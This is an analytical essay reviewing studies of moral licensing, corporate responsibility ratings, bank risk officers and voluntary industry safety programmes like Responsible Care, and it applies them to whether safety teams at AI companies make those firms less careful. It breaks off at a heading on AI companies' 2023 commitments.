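Neither study measured whether the companies behaved worse. Leniency from outsiders gives managers a reason to take less care only if they notice or expect it. A company that did not foresee a smaller fine would have had no extra reason to pay bribes. But an AI developer that repeatedly saw critics excuse short testing periods might come to expect that leniency.

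## Firms that behave responsibly and then irresponsibly

Ratings of company conduct let researchers follow firms for years, whereas most licensing experiments last a single session. Researchers usually test whether a firm's corporate social responsibility (CSR) rating, which measures good conduct, predicts harmful conduct later.

Many of these ratings come from the KLD database, which has about 80 yes-or-no items in areas such as the environment, employee relations and product safety. In *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, Kotchen and Moon (2011) counted a firm's "strengths", such as generous giving, as good conduct and its "concerns", such as hazardous waste, as harm. They kept the two totals separate because a firm can have many of both. All items have equal weight, so a volunteer programme counts for as much as a product safety scandal. The strengths may also be poor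 measures. Kotchen and Moon cite a 2009 evaluation which found that the database's environmental concerns summarised firms' past records well but that its strengths had no predictive value.

### Ormiston and Wong's 49 firms

The best-known test is Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong's *License to Ill* (2013). It covered 49 firms from the 2002 Fortune 500, including IBM, Nike and Pepsi, whose chief executives had received enough press coverage to study. Firms that had done more good later did more harm. According to a news release by Nealon, from Wong's university, the effect was roughly one harmful action for every five good ones.

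The link was stronger under chief executives who publicly displayed their morality in words and actions. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* (Bouzzine and Lueg, 2022) reports that Ormiston and Wong suspected such leaders care about seeming moral without necessarily holding moral values, and use symbolic good deeds as a licence to act irresponsibly. Leaders of AI companies often talk about safety in public, but that alone doesn't reveal whether they are sincere.

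A ratio of one to five could appear without any licensing. Suppose raters find 5 good and 2 harmful acts at a firm that gets little press coverage, and 15 good and 4 harmful acts at a firm that gets a lot. The second firm has ten more good acts and two more harmful ones on record, even if the two firms behave identically. Size causes a similar problem, since large firms run more social programmes and have more staff and subsidiaries that can misbehave. Ormiston and Wong controlled for firm size, but firms of the same size can get very different amounts of attention.

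### Firms that beat their targets

In *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, Perkins, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how firms behave after their social performance ratings land above or below a target. They calculated each firm's target from its own past ratings and those of its peers, then measured how its scores for good works and for harm changed over the following year. They expected firms above the target to do less good or more harm, which would be licensing, and firms below it to do more good or less harm, which psychologists call moral cleansing.

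The archival results fit both predictions. An analysis in the paper's supplement covers 7,412 yearly observations and compares each firm's change with the average change in its industry. For each point by which a firm beat its target, the change in its score for good works was 0.12 points lower than it otherwise would have been, and the change in its score for harm was 0.46 points higher. The pattern held when the researchers defined the target differently and when they used a separate index of damaging news about firms.

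Licensing was weaker at firms with many short-term investors, who leave managers less freedom to act on their own feelings. It was stronger under chief executives who valued achievement and control, although this result was only marginally significant for harm. Both findings suggest that licensing depends partly on managers' psychology.

Regression to the mean could produce much of the main pattern. An unusually good year is partly luck, so the next year tends to be worse even if nobody's attitude changes. Suppose a firm's true conduct never changes and its score is ahead of its target by a + e, where a is a lasting difference and e is this year's luck. Next year brings new luck, so the expected change in its score is −e. In a simple regression, the slope of the change on the lead is

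−Var(e) / (Var(a) + Var(e))

If luck accounts for 13% of the variation in firms' leads, the slope is −0.13, close to what Perkins and colleagues found for good works. Luck would also make firms below their targets improve, which would look just like moral cleansing.

Two of the supplement's results fit this explanation well. Comparing each firm only with itself removes the lasting difference a, so the slope should become steeper. When the researchers replaced industry controls with firm controls, the estimate for good works went from −0.13 to −0.23, and the estimate for harm rose from 0.51 to 0.96. In the index of damaging news, a firm that was one point safer than its target became about 1.06 points riskier the next year, so its whole lead disappeared, as it would if the lead had been mostly luck.

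Licensing could also produce steeper slopes, and luck alone doesn't easily explain why short-term investors matter. But none of the supplement's robustness checks directly tests for regression to the mean, so the archival data are weaker evidence of licensing than they seem from the number of consistent results.

### What managers did in experiments

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers randomly choose who receives the good news. Perkins and colleagues asked participants to play the head of a company and decide how much to spend on good works. Participants also made a potentially harmful choice, such as how much to pollute or whether to use a cheaper supplier with questionable practices. In some experiments, they first read a report on the firm's social record. In others, the researchers directly raised or lowered participants' sense of being a moral person.

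The table compares the neutral condition with the favourable one, in which the firm had a good record or participants felt especially moral. The scales differ between experiments, and notes in brackets mark the statistically significant differences.

| Experiment | Participants | Good works: neutral, then favourable | Harm: neutral, then favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on one firm | 415 | 4.93, 4.86 | 35.8, 43.5 (more harm) |
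| Reports on three firms | 81 | 5.82, 5.43 (less good) | 27.9, 22.6 |
| Repeat of the three-firm experiment | 88 | 5.76, 5.69 | 33.0, 29.9 |
| Self-image changed directly, managers | 217 | 4.97, 4.71 | 40.7, 46.8 |
| Self-image changed directly, students | 689 | 5.61, 5.85 | 46.6, 44.8 |

Only two of these ten comparisons show licensing. The clearer result, for pollution in the first experiment, is equivalent to d = 0.34. In the repeat of the three-firm experiment, people did spend less after a good report if they decided on good works before choosing a supplier. The researchers had not planned that analysis and advise caution about it.

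Bad news had a more consistent effect. In all five experiments, people who read a poor report or felt less moral spent more on good works than those in the neutral condition. This response may also explain the evidence that licensing works through self-image. In the three-firm experiment, a better report improved people's view of the firm and then their view of themselves, and people with a better view of themselves spent less on good works. But that last link was estimated from all three conditions together, so a strong response to bad news could produce it even if good news had no effect. In the repeat, the statistical model still indicated licensing through self-image, although people spent almost the same after a good report as after a neutral one.

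The results for harm are inconsistent. A further experiment with 287 people compared those who felt more moral with those who felt less moral, without a neutral group. Those who felt more moral spent less on good works, but they showed moral consistency in choosing suppliers, with a harm score of 32.6 against 42.7 for those who felt less moral. Perkins and colleagues conclude that the process they describe appears more reliably in good works than in harm. Ferguson and colleagues found nearly the reverse pattern when they combined experiments on individuals. The experiments give some reason to think that pride in an AI company's record could make its leaders less generous with optional safety work, but little reason to expect reckless launches.

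### Awards and outside assurance

Some newer studies measure harm more directly than ratings do. *Moral Licensing at the Top* (Bouwman and Indriawan, 2025) compared American firms whose chief executives won prestigious business awards with similar firms whose chief executives did not. Afterwards, the winners' firms had about 14% more air pollution, measured by the cost of the damage, for up to five years. The difference was larger when shares made up more of the chief executive's pay.

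These awards honour business success, though, so they only loosely fit the idea of a moral licence. Success might make a chief executive overconfident, and Bouwman and Indriawan cite research showing that shareholders oppose management less after such an award. Either could lead to carelessness even if no one felt that doing good had entitled them to it.

*The dark side of CSR* examines corporate social reports, which more closely resemble AI companies' published safety reports. Among American firms from 2002 to 2022, it finds that highly rated firms that paid outsiders to verify their social reports later committed more misconduct. The effect was stronger when the verifier was an auditor rather than a consultant, which the paper attributes to auditors' greater credibility. But it also cites a 2016 study that found less misconduct at firms that published social reports, and a 2019 study outside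 the United States that found less social misconduct only at firms that had their reports verified. The evidence is too mixed to conclude that an outside review of a safety framework would make an AI developer careless.

Whether a firm's good works lead to better or worse conduct may depend on its leaders' values. The University of New Hampshire's *New study examines the decision-making process of company executives* describes a survey of 115 Chinese executives. Their firms' good works were associated with fewer unethical decisions by executives with strong altruistic values and more by those with weaker ones.

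### Good works that follow harm

Firms may also do good because they have already done harm. Kotchen and Moon tested this with data on nearly 3,000 American companies from 1991 to 2005. When a firm's harm score rose by one standard deviation, its score for good works rose by 0.10 standard deviations the following year. The figure was 0.19 when they also compared different firms, so lasting differences between firms seem to account for much of the simple correlation. The effect appeared larger in industries under more public scrutiny.

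Making amends can look like licensing if the harm continues. A chemical company might pollute a river every year from 2001 and start a school programme in 2002 to repair its image. A researcher who compares the company's good works in 2002 with its harm in 2003 will find that the harm followed the good works, but the programme didn't cause the pollution.

Research by Charles Kang, Frank Germann and Rajdeep Grewal supports this explanation. They found that firms which do both good and harm tend to do the good after the harm, to make amends (reported in Gilroy, 2016, *Corporate social responsibility*). Akey, Lewellen and Liskovich, in *Hacking Global Reputations*, likewise find that firms invest in good works after their reputation is damaged. An AI company might expand its safety team after an embarrassing incident. If another incident followed, blaming the larger team would be a mistake.

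Firms may also do good because they expect trouble. Paul Godfrey argued in 2005 that philanthropy can protect a firm's reputation as insurance protects its property. Minor and Morgan, in *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, studied product recalls by large American companies and found that share prices fell less at firms with better social ratings. Firms that were exceptional both at doing good and at avoiding harm suffered almost no loss of reputation.

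This could create a correlation in two ways. A firm that knows its products are risky has more reason to buy such protection, just as people with dangerous hobbies might buy more life insurance. In that case, the good works are evidence of the risk but don't increase it. But a protected firm has less to lose from an accident, so moral hazard may make it less careful.

### Enron and Volkswagen

Papers on moral licensing by firms often open with a scandal. Bouzzine and Lueg use two, Enron and Volkswagen. Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, gave heavily to charity and funded university chairs before the energy company collapsed in one of America's largest frauds. Volkswagen had won praise for its efforts to make its cars greener before investigators found software in its diesel cars that cheated emissions tests. According to *The dark side of CSR*, an outside auditor had verified Volkswagen's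 social reporting.

The two cases are memorable because the firms' conduct contrasted with their image, and researchers chose them for that contrast. If half of 1,000 large firms are known for good works, and every firm has a 2% chance of a major scandal, about ten scandals will occur at firms known for good works, even though good works have no effect on the risk. That is more than enough to supply a journal article with examples. To test for licensing, a researcher also has to count the responsible firms that had no scandal and the scandals at firms that never claimed to be responsible.

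The misconduct may also come first, since a company that is already cheating has a reason to improve its image. Its good reputation would then be a cover for the misconduct rather than its cause. Bouwman and Indriawan, who also begin with Volkswagen, acknowledge that such cases do not prove any single mechanism.

### When the good and the harm concern the same risk

Most of these studies add up conduct from every part of a business, so a firm might earn its good ratings by funding schools and its bad ones by polluting a river. At an AI company, however, safety work and launches concern the same risks.

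Merritt and colleagues' account of credentials implies that licensing is easier in this case, but a good reputation may offer less protection. *Corporate Social Responsibility as Insurance* (2024) predicts that good works soften the reaction to ordinary failures but may not help when the failure is social or environmental. Similarly, the public might forgive a safety-minded developer for a billing error but not for a dangerous model, so the developer would have less reason to relax.

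Kotchen and Moon looked within single areas, though only at whether harm led to later good works. They found that it did in the environment, human rights and relations with local communities. They found no significant link in product quality and safety, the area most like an AI company's safety work.

Safety work also differs from charity because it can prevent the harm being measured. Funding a school does not clean up a river, but a safety team, like a bank's risk officer, is supposed to make the company's own decisions less dangerous. Incidents could therefore fall even if product teams became less careful. A study that compared safety spending with later incidents, as these studies compare good works with later harm, could miss licensing.

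## Banks that appointed chief risk officers

A chief risk officer is an executive who oversees risk across a bank. The post resembles an AI safety team more closely than charity or social reporting does, because a bank makes money by taking risks and creates the post to keep them in check. Colleagues, investors and regulators can see it. But a risk officer mainly protects the bank from its own losses, while many of the harms an AI safety team tries to prevent would fall on outsiders.

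### Risk officers and risky derivatives

Many American banks promoted risk experts to senior posts around the turn of the century, partly to show that they were complying with new laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron scandal. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied the consequences in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) by looking at how the 157 largest American banks used derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an exchange rate.

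The data covered 1995 to 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell then worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives, such as swaps and credit derivatives. They were not more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. A general expansion of trading should have increased the use of both groups, so the officers seem to have been linked specifically to the newer products.

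The university gives JP Morgan as an example. The bank promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and its credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold by 2008. But the whole market for credit derivatives was also growing very fast, so one bank's growth is weak evidence of its risk officer's effect.

One of the two explanations Pernell and colleagues suggest is that the risk officers favoured the new derivatives. Risk managers had gained influence during the banking crises of the 1980s and lost some of it in the boom of the 1990s. To prove their worth, they began to promise higher profits for a given amount of risk instead of just less risk. Pernell told Newswise that risk officers saw derivatives as a way to bring risk up to the edge of what was allowed. According to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a summary of a talk by Dobbin, this is unusual for compliance staff, who more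 often exaggerate the threat of government sanctions to expand their own role.

The other explanation is that managers on the trading desks relaxed because risk had become someone else's job. Pernell and colleagues call this "organizational licensing", drawing on research on moral licensing. But the managers could have relaxed without feeling virtuous. They may have believed that the officer had made trading safer, which would be risk compensation, or expected the officer to take the blame for losses, which would be moral hazard. Any of these three mechanisms would support the claim that a safety team can make other people at an AI company less careful. The first explanation would not, because under it the appointment did not make anyone less careful.

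Data on holdings can't separate the two explanations, since they show what a bank held but not who wanted it. The result for futures and forwards fits both, because risk officers had little reason to promote these old products and managers who had relaxed had little danger to overlook in them.

Other evidence could distinguish between these two explanations. If the officers' own aims caused the increase in risk, it should be largest where officers were trained to maximise returns and had real influence over trading. If managers relaxed, risk should also rise under cautious or powerless officers, and in activities that officers never promoted, such as careless lending. Records of who proposed and who questioned each large trade would be even better evidence.

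Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the 2008 financial crisis, but they had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wonders whether the Canadian officers had different aims or whether chief executives and investors restrained them. Either way, the Canadian case suggests that appointing a chief risk officer doesn't automatically make a bank's traders reckless.

### Whether riskier banks appointed officers first

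A bank that plans to trade more derivatives has good reason to hire a chief risk officer to oversee them. Its risk would then rise shortly after the officer arrived, even though the appointment didn't cause the increase.

Some evidence suggests that riskier firms are more likely to appoint chief risk officers. *CROs mean more debt, says study* reports that Robert Hoyt and André Liebenberg studied 26 American companies and linked new chief risk officers to higher debt. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found that large banks had stronger risk functions if they traded more derivatives, had less capital to absorb losses, or paid their chief executives in ways that rewarded volatility.

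Investors may also have caused both changes. In the 1990s and 2000s they pressed banks to increase returns and adopt formal risk management, and a bank that gave in to both demands would have appointed a risk officer and held more derivatives. In an earlier paper, *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (2016), Dobbin also considered the influence of chief executives and fund managers. Pernell and colleagues may still be right about the direction of cause, but these other possible causes make their study fairly weak evidence that appointing a risk officer raises risk.

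### Risk officers with power

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked how much power and independence a bank's risk staff had. They studied 72 listed banks that held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they gathered six facts about each bank from its public filings:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
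- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board committee that oversaw risk had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined these into one index with principal component analysis, which weights each item so that the total captures as much as possible of the variation among banks. They therefore did not have to choose the weights themselves. But the weights reflect which features tend to occur together, not which ones restrain risk, so the index cannot show whether pay, rank or experienced directors matter most.

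Many banks had a chief risk officer with little power. By 2008 all the banks studied had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, up from 40% in 1994, but the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly observations. In more than two thirds of the observations, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

Banks with a higher index had less tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of days in a year. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, which would reduce the average across all banks from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. Banks with a higher index just before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

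Cautious banks may choose both strong risk functions and safer business. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that suffered most had weaker risk functions in later years, and they did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that each bank has a lasting attitude to risk that affects both its risk function and its choice of business.

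Ellul and Yerramilli still found a link between the index and tail risk when they compared each bank only with itself at other times, which rules out a fixed culture as the whole explanation. But a bank that became more cautious could promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same year. After further statistical tests, they concluded that such changes could not entirely explain the link, though they acknowledged that the effect of risk management is very difficult to separate from the effect of a bank becoming more cautious.

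### Banks that had to create the post

Individual failures show little about whether risk officers work. JPMorgan had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). According to Banking Dive, Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed after a bank run, had no chief risk officer for much of 2022.

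The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and its rules allowed a better test. They required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer. Some banks already met these requirements, and others had to change. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used this difference in two ways, measuring risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

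They first used a method called difference-in-differences to check whether risk fell more at banks that had to create a committee or post than at large banks that already had one. Both groups faced the rest of the new law, so its other effects should roughly cancel out.

The other method, regression discontinuity, compares banks on either side of a size threshold. A bank with $9 billion in assets is much like one with $11 billion, except that only the larger one must have a risk committee. If risk changes abruptly at $10 billion, the committee is a likely cause, though some other banking rules also start to apply at that size.

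Neither method showed that risk committees had a significant effect on share price movements. The second method was unusable for risk officers because only three suitable banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold. The first method suggested that requiring a bank to appoint a risk officer raised its risk by 23% of the typical level, but this result depends on just four banks.

The financial crisis probably explains much of the apparent increase in risk. Suppose risk falls from 3 to 2 at banks that had to appoint an officer, and from 4 to 2 at banks that already had one. Risk fell by one point less at the first group, so the new officers appear to have added a point of risk. But the second group may have started at 4 only because the crisis hit it harder. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that risk rose more during the crisis at banks that already had an officer or a committee.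 When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect of appointing an officer was no longer significant. They also found no significant increase in derivatives trading, the activity that Pernell and colleagues had studied.

The researchers later extended the data to 2018 and described the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). They ran 120 tests with different methods and measures of risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3%, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in 83%. More tests showed higher risk than lower risk, but the tests reuse the same few banks, so they are not independent. The researchers conclude that the requirements had no significant effect. They had thought risk might increase because banks that felt more confident under the new oversight might choose to take more of it.

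Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found no reduction in risk at banks that adopted a risk committee because Dodd-Frank required it. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had smaller losses on their worst days, although their share prices were more volatile overall. Among these voluntary adopters, banks whose committees had more risk expertise also had fewer bad loans. The voluntary adopters may have differed from the other banks in other ways, so the comparison does not show that choosing to have a committee makes it effective.

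The researchers also interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees and concluded that the committees actively monitored management. But the chairs said that regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time. A safety team required by law could similarly spend much of its time on documents for regulators. Stulz and colleagues also note that directors outside the committee may pay less attention to risk. This is the relaxed-manager explanation applied to a board, but they did not test it.

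### Risk managers with a veto

The best evidence that risk managers' power matters comes from one European bank. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, analysed about 76,000 of the bank's mortgage applications from 2008 to 2011. Loan officers, whose pay depended on how much they lent, could approve safer applications alone. Riskier ones also needed approval from a risk manager on a fixed salary, who made the final decision and turned down about a fifth of them.

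A fixed rule decided which applications went to a risk manager, so Berg could compare similar loans just above and below the cutoff. Risk managers' involvement cut the default rate by more than half. In one group of borrowers, loans larger than the value of the home needed a risk manager's approval. Of these, 1.8% defaulted, compared with 5.3% of loans slightly smaller than the home's value, even though the larger loans should have been riskier. The bank extended the rule to more loans in May 2009, and defaults fell sharply among those loans but not among the rest.

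The arrangement created the conditions for moral hazard because the bank blamed excessive defaults on its risk managers, not its loan officers. Loan officers may well have become less careful with the applications they passed on, but if they did, the risk managers more than compensated for it.

A veto can clearly improve the decisions it covers, but Berg's study does not establish how it affects other decisions, and that gap matters for AI companies. Loan officers might also have become careless with the loans they could approve alone, perhaps because they thought the bank's risk managers were handling the serious dangers. Those loans would then default more often, making the reviewed loans look safer by comparison.

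### How the findings fit together

The risk officers whom Pernell and colleagues studied had gained power, because banks had made them executives. Under Ellul and Yerramilli's index, that promotion would count as a stronger risk function. So these studies don't simply show that risk officers make a bank safer if they have power and have no effect if they don't.

Both findings can be true because they concern different outcomes. A bank can hold more risky derivatives and still lose less on its worst days if it manages them well or reduces other risks. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks that traded more derivatives had very slightly lower tail risk. Alternatively, power may make risk staff more effective at whatever they are trying to do, which could include increasing profits.

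Ellul and Yerramilli's index counts both whether a bank has a risk officer and how much power the officer has, so it is also unclear how much each contributes to their result. An earlier version of their paper, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), left out whether the post existed and still found less risk at banks with a higher index. This makes power the more likely explanation, and Berg's study supports it with stronger causal evidence. The evidence that appointing an officer backfires is weak by comparison. The evidence that appointing one has no effect is also limited, because so few banks had to do so, but there is better evidence that committees have no effect.

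The existence of a safety team at an AI company therefore reveals little about whether the team restrains the company, but the bank studies suggest more useful questions.

| Question about the safety team | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Can it stop a launch, or only advise against one? | The risk managers in Berg's study made the final decision |
| Does it report to the board or only to the chief executive? | Ellul and Yerramilli counted a direct line from risk managers to the board as a strength in an alternative index, but did not report its effect separately |
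| How senior is its leader, and does anyone's pay on the team depend on launches? | High rank and pay raise a bank's score on the index, while fixed salaries gave Berg's risk managers no reward for approving more loans |
| Can it get information without relying on product managers? | Berg had to allow for loan officers who might change the details of an application to avoid review |
| Do its members see their job as preventing harm or as making launches possible? | Pernell and colleagues suggest that risk officers promoted risky products because they wanted higher returns |

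By the first test, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less formal power than those risk managers because it only makes recommendations. But formal power doesn't fully determine influence, since executives might almost always follow the group's advice, and a team with a veto might never dare to use it.

The number of launches a safety team has blocked is also hard to interpret. A team that has never blocked one may be powerless, or product teams may take more care because they expect it to refuse unsafe products. To tell which, a researcher would need to see what product teams submitted for review and how often they changed it beforehand. To test whether people had become less careful, the researcher would also need to check whether testing of products the safety team does not review became less thorough after the team gained authority over other products.

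## Voluntary industry safety programmes and members that free-ride

Competing firms sometimes set up a safety programme together. AI companies have made joint safety promises more than once, most recently in September 2026, when six of them signed an accord at the White House. Members of a joint programme can free-ride on each other's work, a problem that doesn't arise with a single company's safety team.

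### A reputation that rivals share

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies' share prices fell too, according to *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003). *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry polls in which only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

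Lenox calls the reputation that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons". Every firm benefits from it, including those that do nothing to maintain it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. The problem arises because outsiders can't tell which firms are careful. If they could, they would reward those firms directly, and the firms would have less need for a joint programme.

Some communities protect shared resources by punishing offenders. In parts of New England, for example, lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. An industry programme's penalties are milder, because competition law limits what rivals may impose on each other and a member that dislikes a penalty can leave.

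Another weakness King and Lenox point out is that a trade association can protect its members by improving their image instead of their conduct, because one firm's pollution hurts other firms mainly through public opinion. Fishermen can't protect themselves from overfishing this way, because good publicity doesn't restore fish stocks.

A voluntary programme can survive free-riding. A company such as DuPont makes up so much of the chemical industry that it may gain from improving the industry's reputation even if smaller firms contribute nothing. The leading AI developers may be in a similar position.

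### How to recognise each problem in data

Without checks or penalties, a programme can suffer from free-riding and from adverse selection, in which firms with poor records join to deflect criticism. It can also create moral hazard, because membership works like insurance. Regulators and campaigners may leave a member alone, and after an accident the member can cite the programme as evidence that it was not negligent. It therefore has less reason to be careful than before it joined.

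The following invented numbers show how these problems would look to a researcher. Suppose new laws and better equipment lead a typical firm outside the programme to cut its emissions from 100 to 80.

| What happens inside the programme | A member's emissions, before and after | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|
| The programme works | 100, then 60 | 20 lower |
| Adverse selection only | 150, then 120 | None |
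| Free-riding only | 100, then 80 | None |
| Moral hazard | 100, then 90 | 10 higher |

Only moral hazard supports the claim that visible safety investment makes a company less careful. A firm that signs a pledge and ignores it may mislead the public, but it is as careful as it would have been without the pledge.

Adverse selection can mislead a researcher in both directions. If a member cuts its emissions from 150 units to 120 and a non-member cuts its emissions from 100 to 80, both have cut by 20%, and joining made no difference. But the programme would look harmful to a researcher who compared final emissions, and helpful to one who compared the number of units cut.

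### Responsible Care

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

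The codes specified practices for firms to follow but not the results they should achieve. The pollution code required firms to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much. King and Lenox observe that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had not expelled anyone.

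King and Lenox tested the programme using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database to which American factories must report their toxic chemical emissions. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

Members tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than comparable companies, as adverse selection would predict. But companies that joined or left after 1990 differed little from existing members, so heavy polluters were not rushing to join to protect their reputations. Many members had belonged to the association before it created the programme, and may never have separately decided to join the programme.

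Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but few companies had joined or left during the period, so there were few changes in membership from which to estimate an effect. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

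The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. From 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest, as one explanation, that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the firms outside it. If so, the programme did some good, but mostly by putting pressure on companies that hadn't joined.

### Allowing for who joins

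A company may join because it finds pollution hard to reduce and hopes to learn from others. Its slow progress afterwards would then not be evidence against the programme. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of a study published in 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this distortion with instrumental variables, which affect whether a plant belongs to the programme but do not otherwise affect its pollution.

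Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs the company less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. They therefore used the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict each plant's membership. This was impossible for companies with a single plant, so for the full sample they used other predictors, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

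The method would fail if the lessons Dow learned in New Jersey also helped it reduce its pollution in Louisiana. It would also fail if long-standing members of the association differed from other companies in some way that affected their later pollution. Statistical checks revealed no such problem, though no check can prove that an instrument is valid.

The early version covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. A simple comparison linked membership to about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee, but most of this difference came from the kind of company that joined. After correcting for that, the estimate fell to between 3% and 5% and was not statistically significant.

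The published version covered 3,278 plants and found a much larger effect. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of reductions.

This is among the strongest evidence that joining a visible safety programme can make firms less careful, because it estimates what the same plants would have done outside the programme. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two versions differ so much, but neither found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average. King and Lenox also suggested that members might report their emissions more cautiously or accurately than other firms. If joining made companies report more fully, their pollution would appear to rise even if it had not,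 and instrumental variables would not correct for this.

If the increase was real, it may have come from moral licensing, where managers felt that joining had earned them some leeway, or from moral hazard, where they faced less outside pressure. Emissions data can't show which it was, but moral hazard seems more likely because reducing outside pressure was one of the programme's purposes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research by Michael Givel, who used the association's formerly confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to prevent regulation.

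In the early version, the programme's effect was worse at plants that were initially cleaner. This resembles the prediction of the safety-performance model described earlier, in which the most careful companies give up the largest share of a safety gain. But the cleaner plants may simply have had more room to get worse.

However, a companion study by the same two economists found that Responsible Care made accidents at members' plants less likely. Both results could be right, because a large explosion makes national news and damages every member's reputation, as Bhopal did, while few people notice a gradual rise in emissions. Companies that share a reputation therefore have good reason to prevent explosions even if they neglect routine pollution. By analogy, a joint programme might make AI companies more careful about spectacular failures but less careful about harms that build up slowly.

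### After outside auditors arrived

By 2002, American laws and regulations covered three quarters of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988. Membership no longer did much to distinguish a company, and the association announced that every member would need certification from independent auditors. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete it. They then had to renew it every three years.

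In a preliminary paper, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared 4,169 plants before and after certification began. Afterwards, members' plants reduced their annual air emissions by about 49,000 pounds more than other plants did.

This is weaker evidence of success than it sounds, because members' plants polluted far more in the first place, like the firm that starts at 150 in the invented example. On a logarithmic scale, which measures proportional change, emissions fell by about 28% at members' plants and 26% elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant. Weak evidence suggests that members had made larger percentage cuts by 2010, so the audits may have taken several years to work.

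The effect may have been so small because the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and checking environmental goals, but did not require its emissions to reach any particular level. Vidovic and colleagues also cite two systematic studies of ISO 14001, an international standard on which the association modelled its certification. Both found that certified plants reduced pollution more than other plants. Outside audits therefore probably help somewhat, but it is unclear whether they undid the increase in pollution that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found.

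### Peer pressure among nuclear operators

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO inspects its members' plants and tells their chief executives, in a private meeting, how the plants compare. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail and concluded that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

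Embarrassment in front of other chief executives is a real sanction, but it can't fully explain INPO's success. The chemical association relied on it too, and held thousands of meetings a year at which leading firms could pressure the rest.

The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that took extra time over safety was less likely to lose business to a rival. INPO had the backing of a powerful government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown its assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO's members could therefore expect serious consequences if they ignored its inspectors.

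The evidence for INPO is weaker than that for Responsible Care in one respect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every firm usually joins a programme at the same time, which leaves researchers with no comparable non-members. Nuclear plants might have become safer without INPO, since Three Mile Island had frightened operators and regulators.

### What AI companies promised in 2023

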